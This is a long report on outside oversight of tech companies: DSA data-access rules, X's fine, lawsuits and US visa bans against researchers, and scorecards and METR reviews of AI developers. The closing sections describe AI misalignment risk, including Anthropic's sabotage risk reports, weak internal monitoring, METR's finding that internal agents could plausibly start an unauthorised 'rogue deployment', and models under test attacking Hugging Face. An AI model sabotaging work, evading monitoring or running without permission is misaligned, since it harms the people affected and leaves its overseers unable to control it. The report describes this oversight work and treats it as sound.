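The largest practical difference from CrowdTangle is what researchers can download. CrowdTangle let them download any public data in its system. Social Media Lab's *A First Look at Meta’s New Content Library and Content Library API* found in an early test that the new library allowed no downloads. Meta later permitted downloads of posts from accounts with more than 25,000 followers, and then lowered the threshold. Bellingcat's *Meta Content Library* now puts it at 15,000 followers for Facebook Pages and 1,000 for Instagram accounts. Researchers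 can still find posts from accounts below the threshold, such as a threatening post on a small town's Facebook page, but they have to study them inside Meta's secure environment.

In a letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), critics also objected that researchers had to refresh their searches every 30 days. Refreshing can protect users who have deleted a post or made it private, but it makes long studies harder because the data may change between the first analysis and the last.

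The library has advantages for researchers who get access. Social Media Lab found that it searched all public posts, while CrowdTangle had covered far fewer. The critics' letter described its Facebook data as limited. The library also includes view counts, whereas CrowdTangle studies relied on likes and shares. Researchers can publish without Meta's approval.

People disagree about how quickly the Meta Content Library provides new data. Tech Policy Press' *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action* criticizes it for lacking CrowdTangle's real-time tracking, whereas Bellingcat describes its updates as nearly immediate. During an election, however, fast updates don't help groups that are still waiting for approval or that Meta considers ineligible.

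### Two rights to data under EU law

Article 40 of the DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers data. Researchers have a right to public information and a separate right to information that only the company has.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts, comments and like counts | Results of internal tests, records of posts that software flagged |
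| Who can apply | Independent researchers, including those at non-profits | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator |

Both rights cover only research on the systemic risks in the EU that platforms must assess. The Weizenbaum Institute notes that researchers can apply from anywhere, but an American scholar cannot use Article 40 to study an American election. Nor does it cover research on risks in Britain. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026), who works for a British taskforce on data access, asks who will be able to check independently whether new protections for teenagers work there.

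The right to public data depends heavily on the platforms, which assess applications from people who may later criticise them. *Art. 40 DSA and Research data access in the German Federal Election* (Rau, Kessling and colleagues, 2025) describes stalled applications, narrow access, poor documentation and unresponsive support before Germany's February 2025 election. Companies also disagree about which data is public, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a lecture by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

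### Applying for a company's internal data

The right to non-public data became usable only on 29 October 2025, when a delegated act, a supplementary law that sets out the procedure, took effect. An application goes through these steps:

1. The researcher checks that public data would not be enough, and then applies through an online portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA.
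2. The coordinator in the country where the platform is based decides whether the researcher meets seven conditions. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish regulator's guide, lists them. They include independence from commercial interests, disclosure of funding, adequate data security and a promise to publish the results free of charge.
3. If the application succeeds, the coordinator sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. Coordinators have 80 working days to reach this point, according to Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver*.
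4. The platform can ask for changes to the request, and the two sides may go to mediation. In Ireland it may also be able to appeal, the law firm Matheson explains in Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.
5. The researcher signs an agreement and receives the data. The regulator can withdraw access if the researcher breaks the terms.

Most applications go to Ireland, where Meta, X, TikTok and Google have their EU headquarters. A study of several platforms needs a separate application for each. Even without complications, the first decision can take about four months, which is longer than most election campaigns.

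DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator told the team that it had failed five of the seven conditions. The regulator found, among other things, that the applicants had not proved their status as researchers or sufficiently shown their independence and data security. Since two of them already had experience with the procedure, the failure was probably due partly to unclear expectations about evidence.

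Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported that a Commission official said at the time that nobody had yet obtained data but the process was improving. Weller said on 16 September that coordinators still had not approved any request. Coordinators have not published the total number of refusals.

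AlgorithmWatch, the German group whose research X had blocked, was among the first applicants. It asked how many people still visit other websites after a Google search and how many stay to read Google's AI-written summaries. Only Google has the complete answer. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say the group is already using its access, but this conflicts with Weller's account, which is 12 days newer.

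Strict vetting is justified because internal data can reveal what people read, watch and write in private. In the 2010s, an academic's app collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and that data ended up with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Platforms cited similar worries about careless researchers when they argued against the new rules. Weller pointed out that the same companies regularly sell data.

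The delay matters because researchers could use internal data to answer questions that they can't answer from published figures, such as whether X's staff cuts weakened its detection of hate speech, or how often Meta's AI reviewers make mistakes in each language. But researchers have to guess which records exist because, according to Weller, the data catalogues that the DSA requires platforms to publish are still superficial.

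### The fine on X and cases against other platforms

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists three breaches: X's paid blue checkmark misled users, its public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and it failed to give researchers public data. The Commission objected that X's terms of service barred researchers from collecting this data themselves and that its application process was full of obstacles.

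X had 90 working days to correct the failings in data access and advertising, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission accepted X's plan in July 2026, more than three years after Twitter had announced the end of free access. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called the fine lower than expected and noted that the Commission had not based it on the revenue of Musk's other companies. The fine, about $140 million, equalled roughly a fifth of X's advertising revenue in the first half of 2026.

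Companies can also use the courts to delay their duties. Amazon won a temporary order postponing its obligation to publish information about advertisers, but a higher court overturned the order, according to Steve Peers (2026), a law professor at Royal Holloway, University of London. Amazon later lost its main case, in which it disputed that the strictest DSA rules applied to it, and has appealed.

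In October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also made it too hard for researchers to get public data. Both companies can respond before the Commission makes any final decision. Meta denied a breach and said it had improved its tools. TikTok argued that looser safeguards could conflict with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The Chinese shopping platform AliExpress avoided a dispute over data access by making commitments that the Commission accepted.

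Non-profits have sometimes gone to court without waiting for the Commission. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin group that studies elections, applied to X in April 2024 for data on political debate before the German election. X refused in November. In February 2025, less than three weeks before the vote, DRI asked a German court to issue an urgent order without a hearing (DRI, 2025).

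The court ruled that X should have granted access, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*. DRI hoped for a precedent, but X later refused it data for research on Hungary's election. A Berlin court then held that DRI should have sued in Ireland, and DRI won only on appeal. A DRI staff member said the group now has to consider with every application whether a lawsuit is worth the time. These cases show that researchers can enforce the right to public data themselves, though a small group has the resources to sue only occasionally.

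### Donated data, test accounts and scraping

Researchers without official data have three main substitutes. Weller recommends combining several methods even when a platform does provide access.

Under EU law, people can ask a company for a copy of the data it has on them, and some donate their copy to researchers. Unlike public posts, this data can show the videos, advertisements and recommendations a person received. Researchers can also compare it with the donor's age or survey answers. However, people who donate may use a platform differently from those who refuse, so the results may not apply to all users. Small samples also miss rare problems. If a scam reaches one user in 1,000, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of 400 randomly chosen donors will have seen it.

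Test accounts are better for finding out how a recommendation system reacts. Researchers might create 20 accounts with the same age and country, and use half of them to watch every dieting video to the end. If those ten then receive many more dieting videos than the other ten, their viewing is the likely cause. This is strong evidence about how the system works, but it doesn't show how many real teenagers watch those videos or what share of their time they spend on them. Real people also have friends, long histories and changing interests that a test account lacks.

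Scraping means using software to copy public pages without a platform's data interface. A well-drawn sample can show roughly how many public posts contain a slur or a certain kind of image, as the random sample of Grok's posts did. A scraper cannot reach private messages or posts that the platform removed before the scraper ran, and it usually cannot tell who saw a post. One researcher told TechCrunch that scraping was among the few options left to people the Content Library did not suit. Scraping often breaks a platform's terms, and researchers risk a lawsuit like the one X brought against CCDH.

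Combining these methods can fill some of the gaps. Test accounts might reveal that an app pushes dieting videos, and donated data could then show whether this happens often among real users. But without the company's records, outsiders still cannot see which harmful posts a platform's software scanned and left up, or what the company learned when it tested a safer design.

### Whether the right covers AI chatbots

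The DSA has no category for AI developers, so Article 40 applies to them only through services that count as platforms or search engines. The article already covers Google's AI summaries because they are part of Google Search. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

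Vermeulen and Lemoine, who advise organisations on technology law, expect this to give researchers rights to both public data and vetted access. The right to public data may yield little, because most conversations with a chatbot are private. Vetted access could be more useful. For example, researchers could study which news sites ChatGPT cites and how often users visit them.

It is unclear how far that access extends. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search, including some in which people ask for advice about their health or personal lives. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission disagrees, researchers may be able to request records of searches but not of conversations that involve no search.

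Article 40 gives researchers no right to data from chatbots that the Commission has not designated, such as Anthropic's Claude. Researchers who study how people use these chatbots depend on volunteers, their own tests and whatever the developer decides to publish.

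## Lawsuits, visa bans and funding cuts against outside monitors

Outside monitors were poorly placed to take on extra work while companies cut their safety staff. Besides losing free data tools, many lost funding or had to spend time and money on legal disputes, mostly in the United States. They have won several important rulings, but a win seldom makes up for the work a small organisation put aside to fight the case.

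The best-known groups have kept publishing despite the pressure. In January 2026, CCDH released its estimate of how many sexualised images Grok had produced, a month after the US government declared CCDH's chief executive deportable.

### X's suit against CCDH

X sued CCDH in July 2023, after the group reported that antisemitic and anti-Muslim hate speech had increased on the platform since Musk's takeover. X accused the group of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers and of choosing posts selectively, according to The Nightly's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*.

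The legal claims, however, concerned how CCDH had obtained its data. X alleged breach of contract and a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law, among other claims, according to Nayar, a legal intern at EFF. X's terms of service forbid scraping. X also alleged that the European Climate Foundation, the other defendant, had let CCDH use its login for a tool that analyses tweets. X sought damages for the advertising it lost after the reports came out.

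The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed X's suit on 25 March 2024 in *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd* (2024). Judge Charles Breyer relied on California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants quickly end suits over what they have said on matters of public interest, as MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit* explains. He wrote that the case was "about punishing the defendants for their speech". It counted against X that it had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that CCDH's reports were false. In a passage reproduced by YubaNet, Breyer wrote that X had "carefully avoided saying" that the reports were defamatory. The ruling therefore protects CCDH's right to publish but does not establish that its figures were correct.

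X appealed, arguing that its claims were about data security, not speech. X's losses came from advertisers' reactions to the reports, not from the copying of posts, though a platform has a legitimate interest in controlling who copies its users' posts. At a hearing in autumn 2026, one appeals judge questioned X's claim for damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

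EFF had asked the lower court to treat X's ban on scraping as void in this case because it was contrary to the public interest. If X wins the appeal, a monitor that collects posts without a platform's permission could face a large claim for damages, even over a report that contains no errors.

### Media Matters and the cost of a defence

X's lawsuit against Media Matters, filed in Texas in November 2023, shows how much the choice of court matters. Media Matters had published screenshots of well-known brands' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. X replied that the group had used an account that followed only extremists and large brands, and had refreshed the page until the advertisements appeared. The criticism is reasonable, since a test account cannot show how often real users see such a pairing.

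Federal courts in Texas do not apply the state's anti-SLAPP law, so Media Matters could not use it to seek early dismissal. A judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2024. By then the group had laid off about a dozen people, and by mid-2025 its legal fees from this and related disputes had reportedly reached about $15 million. Both CCDH and Media Matters had annoyed the company by criticising it to its advertisers, but only CCDH won an early ruling.

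### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are compulsory demands for documents, to at least seven non-profits. They included Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies. Both had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure. OpenAI sent the subpoenas as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Musk. A party to an American lawsuit can demand relevant evidence from outsiders.

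Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case and that this raised questions about who was funding the group. Encode and The Midas Project denied that Musk funded them. Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk better than it accounts for a request for Encode's messages about a California bill on AI safety.

OpenAI was not seeking damages from these groups, so the burden on them was mainly legal fees and time. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said the group also had trouble getting insurance as a result. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team at the time, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

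### Congress and the Stanford Internet Observatory

In 2023 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a leading academic centre for disinformation research, on the theory that its research was a form of censorship. The observatory lost its funding and leadership and wound down under the pressure of the inquiry, broad demands for documents and private lawsuits, according to the judge in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Marco Rubio, et al* (2026), a case about visa bans in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. The subcommittee made similar demands of other researchers and advocacy groups.

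Stanford gave a different explanation in June 2024, saying that outside pressure had not led it to dismantle the observatory and that the founding grants would soon run out. Both accounts may be partly true, since donors have less reason to renew a grant if some of the money will go toward answering subpoenas. The judge was also citing a newspaper report as background and did not have to decide why the observatory closed.

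### How the visa policy expanded

US immigration law allows the secretary of state to bar foreigners, or declare those already in the country deportable, if their presence could seriously harm US foreign policy. They generally can't be barred or deported for beliefs, statements or associations that would be lawful in the United States. The secretary can make an exception only by personally determining that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake, and must notify Congress.

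Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, used these powers against people he accused of censoring Americans:

- 28 May 2025: Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials responsible for censoring protected speech in the United States. An internal memo also covered anyone "complicit in" censorship, and their immediate families.
- July 2025: The State Department revoked the visas of a Brazilian Supreme Court justice, several of his colleagues and some of their relatives.
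- 2 December 2025: A cable reportedly told consular officers to search the CVs and LinkedIn profiles of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies often use to hire skilled foreigners. Officers were to look for work in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, or trust and safety, and to pursue a finding that such applicants were ineligible.
- 19 December 2025: Two weeks after the EU fined X, Rubio declared Imran Ahmed, CCDH's British chief executive and a permanent US resident, deportable.
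- 23 December 2025: Rubio announced that he had barred five people from the country. They were Ahmed, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of the German non-profit HateAid, and Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner.

The cable also threatened the companies' own safety teams. A foreign engineer who had worked on fraud or child protection might have had to hide that work to get a visa, and an American platform that wanted to rebuild its trust and safety team would have had fewer candidates.

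### What the policy cost researchers

The best evidence of the policy's effects comes from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which had earlier surveyed academics about their loss of Twitter data. The coalition, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, formed in 2022 after Meta demanded that two New York University researchers abandon a study of disinformation on its service.

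The coalition suspended its events in the United States. Foreign members living there stayed away from its 2025 summit in Berlin because they feared border officials would not let them back in. The coalition therefore planned two gatherings for 2026, one in the United States and one abroad, which added tens of thousands of dollars in costs that it would otherwise have spent on staff. Some members asked the coalition to remove their names from its website, and others would not put their names to its annual report on the state of the field. Many stopped signing in or keeping shared notes at meetings.

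It also shelved a planned series of workshops on data access, which could have helped researchers struggling with the EU's new application procedure.

Most of these details come from a sworn statement by the coalition's director, Brandi Geurkink, who had an interest in showing harm, and the ruling gives no count of the members who withdrew. But the coalition is unlikely to have cancelled its own events to strengthen a lawsuit, and individual members described similar fears. Emma Briant, a British academic at Notre Dame university, told the court that she censored her own writing and considered the risk of detention even when deciding whether to accept speaking invitations within the United States.

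The bans also forced Melford to cancel meetings with American funders and postpone work, according to a statement in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, a collection of press releases from the coalition's lawyers.

### The ruling of July 2026

The coalition sued the secretary of homeland security, the attorney general and Rubio on 9 March 2026. In May the government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the coalition had suffered no injury, according to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al*. On 14 July Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues.

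The government argued that the policy was a narrow restriction on visas and that Rubio's decision to deport Ahmed was a separate, individual one. Boasberg accepted that the May 2025 memo, read alone, dealt only with visas. But the department had cited that policy in its documents to justify Ahmed's deportation, and a senior official had told Congress that Ahmed was one of the policy's targets. Boasberg therefore treated the visa bans and deportations as one policy.

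The government also blamed the coalition's losses on its members' own choices. Boasberg wrote that this point "has some force, but not enough", because Rubio had warned others doing such work to "reverse course" or face the same treatment. The members' withdrawal was a predictable response to that warning.

The two sides mainly disputed whom the policy covered. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer said that people who argued for more moderation but had no connection to a foreign government had "nothing to fear from this policy". When asked how this fitted the five researchers and non-profit leaders Rubio had already punished, the lawyer said it would be unfair to judge the policy by their cases. Boasberg replied that the government could not announce the cases as examples of its policy and then disown them when they became inconvenient.

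He concluded that the coalition could probably prove that the policy violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The policy threatened people who wanted platforms to moderate more but posed no comparable threat to foreigners who wanted less moderation. Courts call this viewpoint discrimination and almost never allow it.

To suspend the whole policy, Boasberg also had to compare its lawful and unlawful uses. He accepted that the government can act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in the United States, and said that the Brazilian visa bans, at least, fitted that description. Breton was a closer case, because he had written to Musk as a commissioner but was out of office when Rubio barred him. The cable, by contrast, applied to every covered applicant with a background in moderation. The State Department had reportedly looked for evidence that EU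 countries were using the Digital Services Act to censor people, and found none.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy for everyone it covered, not only the coalition's members. The government can still enforce immigration law on other grounds, and Judge Boasberg did not rule on whether any particular person could be deported. He also refused to issue a separate order against retaliation because he considered the remaining risk too hypothetical once the policy was suspended. Members who fear an unrelated investigation or visa problem therefore have little more protection than before.

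### After the ruling

On 8 September 2026, Judge Loretta Preska dismissed Ahmed's lawsuit in New York (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). She wrote that he "very well may have valid causes of action", but that a recent appeal ruling meant she had no jurisdiction to hear them. A temporary order had prevented the government from detaining him since Christmas Day 2025, and she left it in force for five business days so that he could appeal.

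CCDH's *We will not be silenced* (2026) said the group had asked for longer protection. It also quoted Preska's remark that Rubio had acted "without a hint of irony" when he cited freedom of expression as his reason for deporting someone over advocacy.

The two courts reached different results for procedural reasons. US law sends most challenges to an individual's deportation through the immigration system and then to an appeal court, so the man the government had tried to deport under the policy could not get a hearing on his free speech claims in New York. The coalition could not use that route because it holds no visa and cannot be deported. Boasberg therefore let it challenge the policy as a whole, and it won a ruling against the policy.

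In late November 2026 the policy was still suspended, and Boasberg had yet to rule on the coalition's request to clarify his order, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. An appeal could depend partly on whose speech the Constitution protects. In a separate case about economic sanctions, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the First Amendment does not cover what foreigners say abroad (D.C. Circuit, 2026). If higher courts agree, researchers in London or Berlin will have a weak claim of their own. The coalition's case is stronger because Boasberg based his decision largely on the rights of an American organisation, and because the policy also affected people living in the United States.

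### Lost grants and foreign aid

The US government has also cut monitors' funding. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order against "censorship" that described the previous administration's work on misinformation as an attempt to make platforms suppress speech. That April the National Science Foundation, which funds much American academic research, began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities. It said it would not support research on combating misinformation if that research could be used to infringe Americans' freedom of speech. It ended more than 1,000 grants that spring, many of them on other subjects.

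For groups in poorer countries, the loss of foreign aid was probably more serious. The aid agency USAID supported 707 independent news outlets and 279 media-related civil society organisations in 2023, and Congress had set aside about $268 million for such work in 2025. In March 2025 Rubio said the government had cancelled 83% of USAID's programmes. Internews, the non-profit that had reviewed Meta's Trusted Partner channel, was a large recipient of US government money.

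Most of the cancelled aid paid for things like health care and food, so these cuts cannot be counted as retaliation against people who criticise platforms. They may still have damaged oversight more than the lawsuits did. A small newsroom that loses its only editor can no longer report incitement to Meta, and a court ruling about free speech will not provide the money to hire another. Fact-checkers in the United States lost Meta's funding at about the same time.

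### The case that monitors promote censorship

Critics of monitors have a serious argument, because much hateful or false speech is lawful in the United States and several of these groups want platforms to remove it, show it to fewer people or stop it earning money. CCDH has pressed platforms and advertisers to act on its reports. The Global Disinformation Index used to publish ratings of the risk that news sites carried disinformation, and a site with a poor rating could lose advertising even if everything it published was legal. Rubio accused the five people he barred of organised efforts to "coerce" American platforms.

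The argument is strongest where governments were involved. Before the 2020 election, the Stanford observatory helped lead a partnership that reported posts to platforms and was in contact with federal and state officials. House Republicans said this let the government suppress Americans' speech indirectly. Mark Zuckerberg gave them some support in 2024, when he wrote that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove posts about Covid-19 and that the pressure was wrong.

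In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Murthy v. Missouri* that the plaintiffs had not shown that government pressure caused the restrictions on their posts, partly because the platforms had begun to moderate such material before most of the times officials contacted them. The court did not decide whether the officials had acted lawfully.

Courts have been clearer about monitors that act without government power. When the attorney general of Texas investigated Media Matters over its reporting on X, a federal appeals court treated such reporting as a classic example of protected speech. Boasberg took the same view of research on disinformation and of requests for platform data. A company can refuse a monitor's request to delete a lawful post, whereas a government that threatens to deport the monitor for asking is using coercive power that the monitor lacks.

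None of these rulings resolves the complaint about poor methods, which is sometimes justified. In its response to the September ruling, CCDH presented its rough estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children as fact. Even a much lower total would show a serious failure by xAI, but leaving out the uncertainty makes it easier for a company to dismiss the rest of a group's work.

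## How outside groups assess AI developers

Outsiders who study the severe risks of AI models have far less data than groups that monitor platforms, which can collect public posts. A developer may use a new model internally for some time before releasing it to customers, and the model can do damage during that period. In July 2026, for example, models that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face.

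Outside groups therefore rely on three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What outsiders can learn | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | What the company promises and discloses | Whether staff do what the documents describe |
| The model itself | What the model can do in a test | How the company uses and monitors it |
| Confidential material | How well internal safeguards work | Anything the company does not hand over |

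Anyone can read a published document or pay to use a released model, but an outside group needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model or read confidential material.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI developers twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven volunteer experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used research papers, company policies, news reports and companies' answers to an optional survey.

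| Company | Score | Grade | Previous grade | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | None | F |

The scores use the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F nothing. OpenAI's six grades were C+ for risk assessment, C for current harms, C+ for its safety framework, D+ for existential safety, C for governance and B− for sharing information:

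(2.3 + 2.0 + 2.3 + 1.3 + 2.0 + 2.7) ÷ 6 = 2.10

The published score is a little higher, at 2.28, probably because the institute rounds each score down to a letter grade but averages the unrounded scores. A C+ begins at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, and its fall from C+ to C may reflect a very small change.

The index has no fixed penalty for closing a safety team, but reviewers read the news, and any of them could mark a company down for it. If the six areas count equally and all seven reviewers grade each one, a reviewer who lowers a company's governance grade by a full letter takes about 0.02 off its total. That would have been enough to drop Google DeepMind below a C or Meta below a D+, but it would not have changed Anthropic's or OpenAI's grade.

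Staff cuts appear to have little influence on the grades. Meta's grade rose two months after its layoffs in May 2026, although the institute may have gathered much of its evidence before the layoffs. OpenAI's grade fell after it closed its Mission Alignment team, but the reviewers also criticised OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with those pledges rather than the grades.

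The experts' own views also affect the grades. The panel includes Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, one of the non-profits that OpenAI subpoenaed. A reader who thinks pledges to pause are unrealistic would grade some companies more generously. The institute publishes a grade for each area, so such a reader can disregard existential safety, where no company did better than D+, and compare the other grades.

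### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a second scorecard, relies less on judgement. It gives companies one point for each of 100 specific things they disclose about their main models, such as where the training data came from. The 13 companies assessed scored 40 on average, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

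The researchers had made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored some companies, including xAI and Midjourney, for the first time, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, which runs the project. The change in scores therefore does not necessarily mean that companies became that much more secretive in a year.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers 13 companies. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own models, and the researchers had to compile reports for the other six. Anthropic was one of the six, even though it later received the AI Safety Index's highest grade for sharing information. The models assessed, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, are now old.

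A company that closed a safety team would keep its points as long as someone still published the same information. It would lose points only if the documents became less detailed, and outsiders would not learn of this until the next edition.

Scorecards of this kind may also have less public information to draw on in future. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which examined what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure.

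### Testing the model itself

METR, a non-profit with about 35 staff, tests what AI models can do and reviews developers' claims about risk. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's tests of public models on skills useful for AI research. A model that can do AI research could help build a more dangerous successor.

In a typical test of this kind, researchers write a task, such as repairing a faulty training program, and estimate its difficulty from how long a skilled person needs to do it. They then give the model the task and score the result. They repeat this with tasks of different lengths to find roughly the longest tasks the model can usually finish.

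Testing a model on a set of tasks stops working when the model can do most of them. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 before its release, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about what to measure. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities because it did not have enough harder tasks ready to use.

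METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on past trends and partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, so even its assessment of what the model could do depended on the developer's help. Testing a model also does not show whether anyone at the company would notice if it misbehaved.

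### METR's October review of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic completed its *Risk Report* (2026), a long assessment of the dangers of its own models, and later published a redacted version. The part on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, mainly concerns Mythos 5 and a model identified only as "Model 2".

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm unnoticed. It expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about, and considers it very unlikely that its tests have missed a severe and general form. If they have, Anthropic argues, safeguards such as monitoring would still be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

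Three METR researchers read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report, including material withheld from the public. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

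METR's reviewers based their conclusion on the model's inability to carry out complicated sabotage. Such a model is fairly safe whatever its aims are, but this reassurance lasts only until the company builds a more capable one. Reliable monitoring would offer protection for longer, but METR's confidence in Anthropic's monitoring had fallen. Some of the withheld examples led the reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view, and they cannot check METR's interpretation because they cannot see the examples.

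METR called its review "relatively lightweight". It worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not inspect the company's systems itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but made no redactions. After Anthropic commented, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology but changed no conclusions. An unused veto can still make reviewers more cautious, but the review's blunt criticism is evidence that the veto had limited effect here.

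Earlier in the year, METR had reached a similarly split verdict on Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR accepted the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

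### Better access and more redactions

METR's access has varied by project. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and let METR interview staff. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and let METR see the five passages cut from the public version.

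Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a broader pilot in February and March 2026, giving METR access to their most capable internal models and to the unedited text in which the models reason before answering. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made such a deployment very hard to stop.

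In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team has. Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). The table compares the terms of METR's three most important projects in 2026.

| Project | What METR saw | What the company could do |
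|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot | Internal models and information about how staff used and monitored them | Withdraw silently or redact, but not veto the joint report |
| October review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact |
| November assessment | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Redact non-public information |

For the November project, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

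According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's own contribution to research. If that is right, the limited capabilities that reassured METR in October may not last long.

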